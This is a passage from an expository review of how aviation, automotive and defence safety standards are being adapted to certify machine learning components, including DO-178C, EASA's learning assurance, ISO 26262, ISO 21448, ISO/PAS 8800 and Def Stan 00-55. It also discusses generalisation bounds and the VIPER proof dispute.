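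Military crews have made such mistakes too. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and its crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. Because that software was conventional, the case shows that operators defer to software other than AI.

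Ladkin cites Tesla's Autopilot, which drivers are supposed to supervise. In at least two fatal crashes, the car failed to recognise an obstacle (a truck crossing the road in one, a metal guardrail in another) and the driver did not react.

Supporters of limited authority can reply that MIL-STD-882E already allows for some of this. Category 3 requires independent safeguards, and a display that demands immediate action belongs in category 2. On that reading, software in the Patriot's position belongs in category 1 or 2, even if the official procedure leaves the decision to a person. The standard also ranks training and procedures, such as telling operators to be sceptical, as the least effective kind of safeguard, and advises against relying on them alone when an accident could be catastrophic.

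The reply works only if engineers choose the category according to what operators actually do. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists "predictable human interaction" among the elements that designers of safety-critical systems may combine. Engineers could test whether operators are predictable by inserting known mistakes into the network's advice during realistic trials and counting how many the operators catch. If the operators caught few, the network would belong in a higher control category, and its developers would again have to analyse design and code that they cannot interpret.

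## The view that aviation needs new objectives for learning

Engineers who freeze a network or limit its authority still work under rules that do not cover training. Suppose the people who label images for a runway detector mark several hundred taxiways as runways, and the network learns the mistake. The code that runs the network is flawless and passes every code review in DO-178C, because none of those reviews covers the labels. If the same people labelled the test images, the network passes its tests too. Many aviation engineers therefore want to add objectives for data and training to the ones for code.

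### Where the existing standards fall short

*AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020) reports on a study by specialists from Airbus, Boeing, the FAA, NASA and several avionics makers. The specialists found that machine learning disrupts the usual method because data sets replace written requirements and engineers can no longer understand a design by examining its structure. If developers supply pictures of pedestrians instead of a written rule, for example, the pictures may omit important situations, and nothing guarantees that they represent what the system will encounter in service.

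Redman and colleagues concluded that "a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification". This conclusion partly conflicts with the level D workflow of Dmitriev and colleagues, who counted labelled training images among the network's requirements but also kept written ones.

SAE International, an American engineering standards body, and EUROCAE merged their AI committees, G-34 and WG-114, in June 2019. The joint committee's first task was to compare existing aviation standards with how people develop machine learning. It published the results in April 2021 as SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a 61-page "statement of concerns" usually called AIR6988.

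Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer summarise the concerns in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The existing standards do not cover specifications that consist partly of data, so they offer no way to judge whether the data are complete, correct and representative. Gaps in the data can cause unintended behaviour that conventional tests are poor at finding. Designers and pilots may be unable to explain an output. Other equipment on the aircraft has to work with a component whose accuracy is probabilistic.

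### A second V

Aircraft developers usually draw their work as a V. Going down the left side, they break the aircraft's requirements into requirements for systems, and then for individual items of software and hardware. They write the code at the bottom. Going up the right side, they test the items, then the systems, then the aircraft, each against the requirements at the same level on the left.

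In a joint project that began in July 2019, EASA and Daedalean added a second V for data and training, turning the V-shaped diagram into a W. EASA called the new cycle "a key enabler" for certifying machine learning. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report on the follow-up project, lists the cycle's steps. EASA calls the whole activity learning assurance, meaning planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its performance requirements and handles inputs it has not seen before.

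In *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021), Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues tried the process on a landing system for small aircraft, in a joint project with the FAA. The system has one forward-looking camera and works in daylight and clear weather. One neural network finds runways in the camera image, and another extracts the shape of the chosen runway. Conventional software then uses that shape to calculate the aircraft's position.

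The team still starts by writing requirements that state the conditions in which the system must operate and how accurate it must be. It uses these to write requirements for the network and its data, which reviewers can check in the usual way.

The team then collects pictures of runways and marks the correct answer on each. The pictures must cover the required range of distances, angles, weather and airports. Random marking errors tend to average out, but an annotator who always puts a runway corner too far left teaches the network to do the same. The team divides the pictures into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate networks, and a test set that it puts aside. The evidence from this step consists of records of where the pictures came from, checks on the labels, and charts of the conditions the pictures cover.

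Before training, the team sets up the computers and software and chooses a measure of error, the candidate designs and a method for choosing between them. A reviewer can later compare this plan with what the team did. Training produces a log of each run, with its settings and its scores on the validation set.

Next, the team runs the winning network on the test set to get an error rate for new pictures and a list of failures for the safety engineers. Balduzzi and colleagues also studied the network's worst answers and blurred small squares of the pictures to see which parts affected the result. Cima and colleagues corrected the first project's report on this step because its wording could have led developers to use the test set while still choosing between networks.

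Developers then move the network from the training computers to a flight computer, which may store the weights with fewer digits. They record each conversion and show that it has not made the answers worse. They repeat the accuracy tests on the flight computer, measure running time and memory use, and test the network together with the conventional software around it. An independent check of the data follows, to confirm that the team used the pictures as planned and that the pictures match the requirements. Finally, the team tests the whole system against its original requirements.

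In March 2021, the landing system flew eighteen approaches in Florida with FAA researchers present. Balduzzi and colleagues reported that it performed well and that they understood its failures. On the second flight, the camera's fixed aperture and short exposure made the pictures darker than the scene looked to people. A requirement such as "daylight" must therefore describe the light that reaches the camera, because a pilot may see a runway clearly when the network cannot detect it.

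The trial shows that a team can follow the W-shaped process on a realistic system. It is weak evidence that the process makes networks safer, because nobody built a comparable system without it and because Daedalean had helped devise the process, built the landing system and written the analysis.

### What a generalisation bound can promise

A network generalises if it works on inputs that its developers never tried. Balduzzi and colleagues describe the W-shaped process as a way to obtain guarantees about this, and EASA's guidance has an objective, LM-04, that asks developers for quantified generalisation bounds. Such a bound limits how much worse a network can be in service than in development. It typically has this form:

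P(E_out < E_in + ε) > 1 − δ

E_in is the network's average error on the developers' examples, and E_out is its average error on all the inputs it could receive in service. ε is the margin between them, and δ is the chance that the examples were misleadingly easy.

One simple bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. It applies when each answer is either right or wrong. If developers pick one network out of *M* possible ones by its results on *n* independent examples, the margin is

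ε = √[(ln *M* + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2*n*]

Suppose they test a finished network on 10,000 new pictures and accept a 1% chance of being misled. They chose the network before they saw its results on these pictures, so *M* is 1 and ln *M* is 0:

ε = √(4.6 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 0.015

If the network gets 1% of the test pictures wrong, the developers can be 99% confident that its true error rate is below 2.5%, a margin of 1.5 percentage points above the measured rate. If they had used those pictures to choose among 100 finished networks, the margin would have been about 2.1 points. This is why Cima and colleagues wanted developers to carefully control how they used the test set.

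The same formula gives a useless answer for the training pictures. Training chooses the weights that fit those pictures well, so *M* is the number of networks that training could have produced. A million weights of 32 bits each have 2^32,000,000 possible settings, which makes ln *M* about 22 million. With 100,000 training pictures, the margin is

ε = √(22,000,000 ÷ 200,000) ≈ 10.5

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound excludes no possible error rate. The developers would need about 48 billion pictures to reduce the margin to 0.015.

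Mathematicians have found tighter bounds, but the problem is hard because large networks can memorise their training data. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to 50,000 pictures in ten classes and trained standard image classifiers on them. The classifiers learned the labels perfectly, then got about 90% of new pictures wrong, which is no better than guessing. A bound based only on the type of network and the number of pictures must be loose enough to cover this result, even when the labels are correct.

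Researchers can do better by analysing the particular weights that training found. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy did this in 2017 for a small network that sorted handwritten digits into two groups. Their bound guaranteed an error rate below about 16%, while the measured rate was about 3%. This was an advance, but a bound this loose would not help certify a landing system. For now, the test set gives the useful estimate, so developers will probably have to meet LM-04 largely by testing.

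Even the test-set calculation assumes that the pictures are independent and were taken in the same conditions as those in service. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces thousands of nearly identical ones on a single approach, which provide much less evidence than pictures from thousands of separate approaches. The bound also applies only to the average error rate. If 1% of approaches are into a low sun, a network with an error rate of 1% could fail on all of them.

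### The draft standard

The joint committee built its machine learning standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, around the W-shaped process. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, describes the seventh draft. The standard covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic control. Its first issue is limited to supervised learning, meaning training on labelled examples, and to functions no more critical than level C. The committee left cybersecurity and human factors to separate groups and put off reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, until a second issue.

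The committee also excluded online learning, as most earlier assessors had. Redman and colleagues had also objected that pilots train for an aircraft that behaves consistently, and they recommended that developers have any retrained version certified before it flies.

The draft introduces the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need. It makes sense to group these because a network trained on pictures of a certain brightness may fail if someone changes the code that adjusts brightness. Developers write requirements for the constituent and take it through data management, model design and verification. They then implement it under the existing versions of DO-178C and its hardware counterpart, DO-254. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that developers have to put the parts together before checking whether the implemented model still behaves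 like the trained one, because tests of individual items cannot show this.

The draft covers quality criteria for data, how to collect and prepare it, and how to divide it into training, validation and test sets. Developers must verify the data sets as well as the model.

Developers also have to define an operational design domain. The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the range of inputs for which engineers design the model's behaviour. A list of minimum and maximum values may not be enough. An aircraft may be able to fly at its highest speed and at its lowest altitude but not both at once, so data for that combination would be useless, while other combinations need many examples. In 2023, Fateh Kaakai, one of the committee's chairs, and colleagues proposed defining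 the domain by the data the model will receive, including unusual but possible values.

The domain partly replaces a specification. Engineers cannot write down what every runway looks like, but they can state the distances, angles and light levels at which the network must recognise one. However, they can only list the conditions they think of. If nobody thinks of painted markings on a closed runway, the data set can cover the whole domain and still contain no pictures of them.

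### A late standard

In 2021, Balduzzi and colleagues expected the committee, which had more than five hundred members, to publish the standard by the end of 2022. SAE's first ballot did not end until April 2025, and it produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited the public to comment from 1 August to mid-September. The committee was then aiming for publication in June 2026.

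The standard missed that date as well. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still listed it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026, and it appears not to have been published by early December. The supporting information and worked examples are targeted for June 2027, so developers may have to apply the standard for six months without them. Levels A and B will take longer, because the committee has not agreed on even initial guidance for them.

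### Europe and the United States

EASA wanted general guidance in place before it approved any products. It sorts AI by how much people are involved. Level 1 assists people, Level 2 works with them as a team, and Level 3 is advanced automation. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E. EASA published guidance for Level 1 in 2021 and added Level 2 in 2024. Until there are formal rules, it applies this guidance to individual projects through special conditions and certification review items, as it did with Daedalean's traffic detector.

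According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will not at first accept learned components at assurance level A or B. It also will not let developers give a learned component a lower level just because it is part of a larger system. That would seem to rule out Dmitriev and colleagues' proposal to build a level C function from two level D networks.

EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, partly in response to the European Union's AI Act, and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the rules cover Levels 1 and 2, and that a second proposal would fit them into the regulations for each part of aviation. Ryan reports that the consultation closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not answered the comments by September. In June 2026, EASA also extended its guidance to Level 3, to reinforcement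 learning and to symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules, so the guidance already covers techniques that the committee has left for later.

The FAA began with individual projects instead. In its 2024 roadmap, it tells applicants to use the existing rules except where they are clearly inadequate, and to start with functions that do little harm if they fail. The FAA will consider "learned" AI, which no longer changes, before "learning" AI, which continues to change.

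In an early project, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend a cruising altitude to the pilot, a level D function. Collins described the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed in an issue paper on how the company could show compliance. The agreement gave this one network an accepted route to approval but did not itself certify it. The network was also an easy case, because it replaced a conventional algorithm that needed more computing power, and testers could presumably compare the two.

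The FAA has since told industry that applicants should state how closely a finished model's outputs match the expected ones, how large an error to expect on new inputs, and how confident they are in that figure. They should also show how much a small change in the input alters the output, how the model behaves inside and outside its operating domain, and whether the data cover that domain. These are requirements for evidence rather than a general standard. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of an American research project, still recommended new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

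### Old forms and new evidence

The new objectives keep much of DO-178C. The severity of a failure still determines how much work developers must do, and some of the checking is still independent. Version control now also covers data and training settings. Under EASA's guidance, developers must qualify the training software only if they want credit for the training process itself, and EASA prefers that they rely on checks of the frozen model.

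The new objectives keep a weaker form of traceability. Developers can trace a model back through its training run to the original pictures, but they cannot trace a requirement to particular weights. If a detector misses wet runways, developers can check the records to see how many wet runways were in the training set, but to fix the problem they have to add pictures, retrain and test again. The new objectives also drop the assumption that people can specify the behaviour completely and read the finished design.

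Critics can object that this is the old paperwork without the reasons for it. Reviewing source code is useful because a reader may find a mistake in it. A reviewer of a training log can confirm that the team followed its plan, but cannot tell from it whether the network will recognise a wet runway. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA similarly thinks the draft standard puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the model that will fly. Martyn Thomas made much the same criticism of DO-178 in 2005.

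No one has shown how much of this work each assurance level needs, either. Agogino and colleagues listed many kinds of relevant evidence, from data checks to mathematical analysis of the network, but left how much is sufficient to a later edition. Holloway and Graydon had found the same gap in DO-178C, but aviation had decades of service experience with that standard by then, whereas it has almost none with learned components.

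The committee did not answer these critics by name, but it defended its approach at the FAA meeting in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE argued that the process is one of several safeguards. Engineers still analyse the hazards of the whole system, and they may not use the standard for anything above level C or for a network that learns in service. System-level requirements also set the performance that the model must reach. This answer is reasonable for low-risk functions, where the limits on use provide much of the protection, but it is less helpful for levels A and B, where developers would need to rely more on the evidence about the network.

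The presentation takes the traditional view that a deployed model is software and is therefore "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. This is hard to reconcile with its statement that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Both can be true only if "correct" means that the model makes no more mistakes than its requirements allow, as in the runway-sign studies. Aviation's safety engineers, who left software failure rates out of their calculations, would then have to include the mistakes that a learned component is allowed to make.

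## How the car industry moved beyond ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic systems, defines safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk". It covers only risk from malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a programming mistake.

A neural network that detects pedestrians can miss one even when nothing has malfunctioned. The camera takes a good picture, the computer does the arithmetic correctly and the code contains no mistakes, but the network gives the wrong answer. If engineers called that wrong answer a malfunction, every network that ever makes a mistake would be faulty, and no repair would fix it.

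### Where machine learning conflicts with the standard

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), by Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo, identified five places in the standard where a learned component would need different treatment from a programmed one.

| Area | Conflict | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Drivers may stop paying attention, or lose skill, because the automation usually works | Widen the definition of a hazard beyond malfunctions |
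| Faults | Mistakes can lie in the training data, the network's layout or the learning algorithm | Require fault-finding tools designed for machine learning |
| Specification | Developers use a training set, which is always incomplete, in place of a full specification | Accept partial specifications where full ones are impossible, and set requirements for the data |
| Architecture | One network may replace a whole system of separate parts | Allow machine learning only inside individual components |
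| Software techniques | Many required techniques make sense only for code written as step-by-step instructions | State the purpose of each technique instead of its details |

Salay and colleagues thought the new kinds of fault would cause little trouble for failure analysis. Any fault in training leads to a wrong output for some input, which is also how ordinary software usually fails. They were more concerned about drivers slowly losing skill, which does not count as the foreseeable misuse that ISO 26262 already covers.

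They also doubted that better training data could reduce errors enough for the most critical functions. They recommended backups, such as a second pedestrian recogniser trained on different data. However, later measurements by Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that two networks may make many of the same mistakes.

The car industry has moved towards end-to-end driving, in which one network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Engineers normally divide a driving system into parts, such as lane detection and path planning, so that assessors can understand each one. An end-to-end network may develop internal parts of its own, but retraining it on slightly different data can rearrange them arbitrarily. Salay and colleagues therefore wanted ISO 26262 to discourage the design. Eight years later, the 16 practitioners and researchers interviewed for *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled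 Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) repeatedly described a shift towards it.

### Specifying a pedestrian

ISO 26262, like DO-178, requires developers to refine requirements step by step. "Identify pedestrians" is a good top-level requirement because engineers can trace it to the hazard of hitting someone. But the next step is to write down what a pedestrian looks like. Spanfelner and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that this may be impossible, and Salay and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people define such categories partly by example.

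Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, explored how well written rules could define a pedestrian. One rule is that anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is a pedestrian. That is nearly always true, but it leaves out a person in a wheelchair or someone half hidden by a parked car. It also relies on "leg" and "arm", which are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian" is. Another rule, that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, excludes lamp posts but not postboxes.

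Partial rules are still valuable because each one applies to an unlimited number of pictures, not just those in the training set. For example, a network should still recognize a pedestrian when snow starts to fall. Developers can test this rule by adding artificial snow to their pictures and checking that the network's answers stay the same. They can also build rules into the training, or into a monitor that rejects impossible answers while the car is driving.

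Salay and Czarnecki proposed that developers first decide whether they need machine learning, and program any safety requirement they can fully specify. For a car that only has to avoid hitting things, the requirement could be "detect obstacles within 10 metres", which they thought engineers could specify precisely and implement with radar or laser sensors. But a car that can recognise pedestrians can allow for their sudden changes of direction. The proposal is sensible, though engineers would still have to define "obstacle" more precisely, for example by deciding whether the car should brake for a plastic bag.

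### How much of the old method still works

ISO 26262 lists software techniques, and how strongly it recommends each one depends on the ASIL, the car industry's assurance level, which runs from A to D. In 2017 Salay and colleagues examined the 34 techniques for individual software components and found that about 40% did not apply to learned components at all. A ban on using one variable name for two purposes, for instance, is irrelevant to a table of weights. Other techniques needed adapting, such as the walk-through, in which people read the code together. Some worked unchanged, including tests at the boundaries of the input range.

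The 2018 assessment was more thorough. Salay and Czarnecki went through the standard's software requirements one by one, asked whether each made sense for a learned component, and adapted it or wrote a new one where it did not. They also calculated how many of the methods for checking software would survive if engineers had no specification, or could not interpret the implementation. A highly recommended method counted twice as much as a recommended one. If the standard highly recommends two methods and recommends a third, for example, losing one of the first two leaves

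(2 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2 + 1) = 60%

They did this for each ASIL and averaged the results. "Verification" here means checking a design or program against its specification, for instance by inspection, and "testing" means running it.

| What engineers have | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| An interpretable program but no specification | 50% | 52% |
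| A specification but no interpretable program | 26% | 97% |

Engineers who build a pedestrian detector usually have neither. Salay and Czarnecki gave no score for that case, but its score could not exceed the lower figure in each column, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods would remain. The scores depend on the researchers' judgement of which methods apply, and they measure how strongly the standard recommends each method, not how many faults it catches.

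One proposed new requirement would make developers investigate why a test passed. For example, a network may recognise a pedestrian in a test picture because of the zebra crossing underneath, and then miss someone who crosses elsewhere.

### The computers and code beneath the model

Defenders of ISO 26262 can argue that the chip and the code that runs the neural network are still ordinary engineering. Salay and Czarnecki accepted much of this. They assigned run-time error handling to the software platform beneath the model, and found that tests of interfaces, memory use and processor use apply without change.

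If a stray particle flips one bit in a chip's memory and changes a neural network's weight, the network may start to miss pedestrians. The cause is a random hardware fault, the kind of fault ISO 26262 was written for, and a common remedy is memory that detects and corrects such errors. The standard also requires engineers to stop less critical software from interfering with more critical software on the same computer. For instance, a network that shares a chip with the monitor supervising it must not be able to overwrite the monitor's memory.

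ISO 26262 is still worth keeping, but it does not help when a neural network misses a pedestrian while running on a working chip. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) concluded from a survey and workshops with Swedish carmakers that closing this gap required new standards, not incremental updates to ISO 26262. ISO largely took this approach. The second edition of ISO 26262, published in 2018, extended the standard to trucks, buses and motorcycles and left machine learning to other documents.

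### Hazards from a system that works as designed

ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when the equipment works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. ISO published a preliminary version in 2019 and the full standard in 2022. Engineers using it sort driving scenarios into four groups.

| | Developers know about it | Developers do not know about it |
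|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | They have evidence that the car copes | The car would cope, but nobody has checked |
| **Unsafe** | They must reduce the risk | They must search for it, in simulation and on the road |

The aim is to make both unsafe groups small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, which happened before the standard existed, is an example. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified the woman pushing her bicycle, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path.

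An engineer using ISO 21448 would first separate what the standard calls the triggering condition, a person pushing a bicycle across an open road, from the weakness it exposed, which was the discarded record. If Uber's developers had not foreseen this combination, the crash changed the scenario from unknown and unsafe to known and unsafe. They could then improve the software, keep the car off such roads, or add independent emergency braking.

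Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed. It told investigators that the new version, given the sensor data from the crash, recognised the woman in time to brake. This is good evidence that the software can handle that recording, but to call the scenario safe, developers would also have to test it with different lighting, speeds and clothing, and with a pram or a shopping trolley instead of the bicycle.

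Unknown scenarios are harder because nobody can list them. If a dangerous situation arises once in 10 million kilometres on average, a test fleet that drives a million kilometres has about a 90% chance of never meeting it. Developers therefore also search for these scenarios deliberately, for example by combining unusual weather, objects and movements in a simulator.

Salay and Czarnecki noticed that the 2018 draft dealt with these weaknesses through hazard analysis and tests of the whole vehicle, but had no requirements for software development like those in ISO 26262. A developer who learned that a car fails to detect people with prams would find nothing in the draft about how to collect pictures of them or retrain the network.

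### A life cycle for AI components

ISO filled much of that gap in December 2024 with *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, usually called ISO/PAS 8800. It requires developers to consider "output insufficiencies", which are wrong or inadequate answers from a working model, alongside systematic errors and random hardware errors. It thus combines the concerns of ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 for a single component.

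Developers start with the vehicle's safety requirements and work out what the AI component must achieve, how they will measure it and what score is good enough. They then choose a model type, an architecture and measures for development and training, and must justify these choices in an argument that the component is safe.

The data have their own life cycle. Developers write requirements for a data set, design it, collect and label the examples, and check the data set against the requirements and the conditions on the road. They analyse how mistakes in the data could cause danger and maintain the data set as conditions change. After the car goes on sale, they monitor the component's performance, investigate problems, and reassess the component when they retrain it.

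BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) works through part of this process for an object-detection network. It is a teaching example from the British standards body, so it offers no evidence about accidents. ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on principles and does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks, which leaves a lot to the judgement of developers and assessors. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full ISO standard, and ISO already lists this one for revision.

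### What practitioners meant by "requirement", "test" and "failure"

Interviews with people in the industry suggest why such documents were hard to write. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners from five companies in the Swedish car industry, including a safety engineer, system architects, data scientists and machine learning engineers. To protect the interviewees, the researchers did not reveal who had which job. The quotations therefore show that ideas differed within the industry, but not whether they differed by profession.

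One participant used "requirement" as ISO 26262 does, giving the example that the car should not collide with an object more than once in a billion hours and that engineers should divide that goal among smaller and smaller parts of the system. Another rejected that approach, saying it would be "impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements". A third treated requirements as the team's current best interpretation, which could change whenever the team learned something. The researchers thought these differences came partly from training, since data scientists without a software background often build the learned components.

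The difficulty was greatest where requirements had to be turned into data. One participant described labelling whether other vehicles were in the car's own lane, and asked which lane counted as its own during a lane change. Annotators gave inconsistent answers, so the network learned from several unwritten definitions. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023) drew on the same seven group interviews and found that companies also lacked good measures of how varied their data were. Carmakers therefore struggled to tell suppliers what to deliver. Some clients sent a labelling company precise accuracy targets along with data that made those targets impossible to meet.

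"Test" also had two meanings. In the traditional process, a test shows whether the product meets an existing requirement. Some of the 19 used tests to find out what the requirement should be. One said "We have to learn through testing", and described starting with a rough set of requirements and discovering on real roads how the car should behave. This is a reasonable way to develop a car, but developers then need fresh tests to show that the car meets the requirement, for the same reason as in the runway-sign study.

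The deepest disagreement was over the meaning of "failure." Salay and Czarnecki noted that under ISO 26262 every failed software test is serious, because programmers can correct the software for any case they know about. Machine learning developers expect some wrong answers in every test set and ask whether there are few enough. One of the 19 asked whether a detector would be good enough if it found every pedestrian but half of its alarms were false.

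Participants in the workshops run by Borg and colleagues wondered whether they could treat a network's mistakes as hardware failures, for which ISO 26262 does allow a rate. The strictest target is less than 10⁻⁸ per hour. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces

30 × 3,600 = 108,000 pictures an hour

To meet the target, the network could make only about one dangerous mistake in ten trillion pictures. A network that is right on 99.99% of pictures makes about 11 mistakes an hour. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because most mistakes last only a moment and the car combines many pictures and sensors, but it shows how much the two ideas of an acceptable failure differ.

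In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) report the same complaint from ten interviews, mostly with people who worked on cars. One interviewee said ISO 26262 gives failure rates for hardware but takes a "completely process oriented approach" to software. Four said they could see only a model's inputs and outputs, so they could not work out how it would fail. This is a practical objection to Salay and colleagues' view that existing failure analysis would be enough. One reason they could not see more was that a supplier had refused to reveal how its model worked, which had nothing to do with neural networks.

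Borg and colleagues also surveyed 49 practitioners in 2017, of whom 20 worked mainly on cars and 14 in aerospace. Twenty-nine said their organisations found machine learning particularly difficult to verify and validate, and only ten thought their organisations were well prepared for it. One respondent called machine learning the "end of predictability". None considered themselves machine learning experts, so the survey mostly records the views of people working on safety.

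These problems remained in 2025, when Saeeda and Abraham carried out their interviews. They found that teams often updated a model before anyone updated the requirements, so the documents described an earlier version of the system. A traceability record could then link a test to an outdated requirement.

### International rules for automated driving

In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for fully self-driving cars. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety throughout the product's life, test the car in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and show that their simulators are credible. They must also record safety data in the vehicle and report how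 it performs after sale.

The forum approved two texts because countries regulate cars differently. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that have joined a 1958 agreement to recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It covers cars, buses, trucks and some lighter vehicles. The other text, a Global Technical Regulation, also serves countries outside that agreement, such as the United States and China. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports that China is basing a national regulation on the draft but adding more detailed provisions.

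Both texts require a safety case, a structured argument that the American standard UL 4600 also requires. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that regulators chose this instead of a single performance score. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service. The car industry had trouble agreeing on what counts as a failure, so it would also have had trouble agreeing on a pass mark. But without one, each manufacturer has to argue that its car drives as well as a competent person, and each authority has to decide whether it believes the argument.

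Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before late January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. The draft reached the Secretary-General on 28 July, and countries have six months to object to it (United Nations, 2026). The European Union already approves fully automated vehicles under its own rules, and has amended them to add requirements for cars that park themselves.

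## The view that developers should argue a safety case

Supporters of safety cases, which the UN now requires for driverless cars, think no fixed list of activities can suit a technology people are still learning to build. They want every developer to state a claim about the product, present evidence, and explain how the evidence supports the claim. The explanation matters because good evidence may support a different claim from the one the developer makes. For example, a detector that finds 99% of the pedestrians in 10,000 daytime photographs may still miss most pedestrians at night.

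Rushby argues that standards and safety cases are more alike than they look. A standards committee debates what evidence would show that a typical system is safe, and so in effect builds a safety case for a class of products. But it usually publishes the list of evidence without the argument. A developer with an unusual product can then produce everything on the list without anyone noticing that the list does not suit the product.

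The British Ministry of Defence came to rely on safety cases after a long dispute about ordinary code.

### The dispute over formal proof

*The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* (Tierney, 1991) traces the two standards to work inside the ministry in the early 1980s. The ministry released drafts in 1989, which caused much controversy, and issued revised versions as interim standards in April 1991. Def Stan 00-56 covered hazard analysis, which developers used to identify the critical parts of a computer system. Def Stan 00-55 covered the software for those parts, and most of the argument was about its demand for formal methods.

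The demand mattered beyond the ministry because it applied to a large and influential industry (Bradley, 1993, *Requirements for Defence Standard 00–55*). In Parliament, an MP asked why the ministry was writing its own standard when an international one was on the way. The minister replied that officials were consulting Britain's representatives on the international working group so that the two standards would have as much in common as possible (Hansard, 1989). That group's work later became part of IEC 61508.

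Engineers also disagreed about what formal methods could do. Barroca and McDermid noted in *Formal methods use and relevance for the development of safety* that each side tended to exaggerate the other's position. Critics claimed that supporters thought formal methods solved the whole problem, and supporters claimed that critics thought they were useless.

The ministry's own microprocessor, VIPER, showed how much the word "proof" mattered. Researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment designed it for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear plant control. In *The fangs of the VIPER*, MacKenzie (1991) calls it the first commercially available microprocessor whose makers claimed to have proved its design correct.

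The designers described the chip at several levels of detail, from its overall behaviour down to its logic gates. A complete proof would show that each description agreed with the one above it. Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge used theorem-proving software to work on the upper levels, but the proofs did not reach the gates. For the rest, the designers relied partly on simulation and less formal reasoning. Cohn also pointed out that a proof can only compare one description with another, so it cannot show that a physical chip matches its description or that the specification is what users need.

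In a 1988 report, Cohn warned that people might take the claims about VIPER as a promise that its design could not fail, which "could have catastrophic results". *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS* (Windley, 1990) circulated a *Computer Weekly* article reporting that Teknis, an Australian company using the chip to control railway signals and crossings, had threatened to sue for misrepresentation. Consultants working for NASA had concluded that "Viper has not been formally verified", and the project's former chief scientist had agreed. The ministry replied that this was "a matter of interpretation of the words" and that no VIPER chip was known to have failed. Charter Technologies, which held the licence to sell the technology, later sued the ministry but went into liquidation before the case came to court.

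MacKenzie concluded that people disagreed fundamentally about what "proof" meant. Cohn used the word as logicians do, for a sequence of valid steps from stated assumptions, while VIPER's promoters used it for a broader body of checking. The partial proofs were good evidence that some descriptions of the chip agreed with each other, but the promoters offered them as evidence for a much larger claim. If developers have to write down each claim next to its evidence, this kind of overstatement is less likely to go unnoticed.

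### From required methods to goals

The Ministry of Defence replaced the interim versions with *Def Stan 00-56* in 1996 and *Def Stan 00-55* in 1997. McDermid reports in *Evolution of the UK Defence Safety Standards* that companies had by then used the standards for several years, and some wanted changes.

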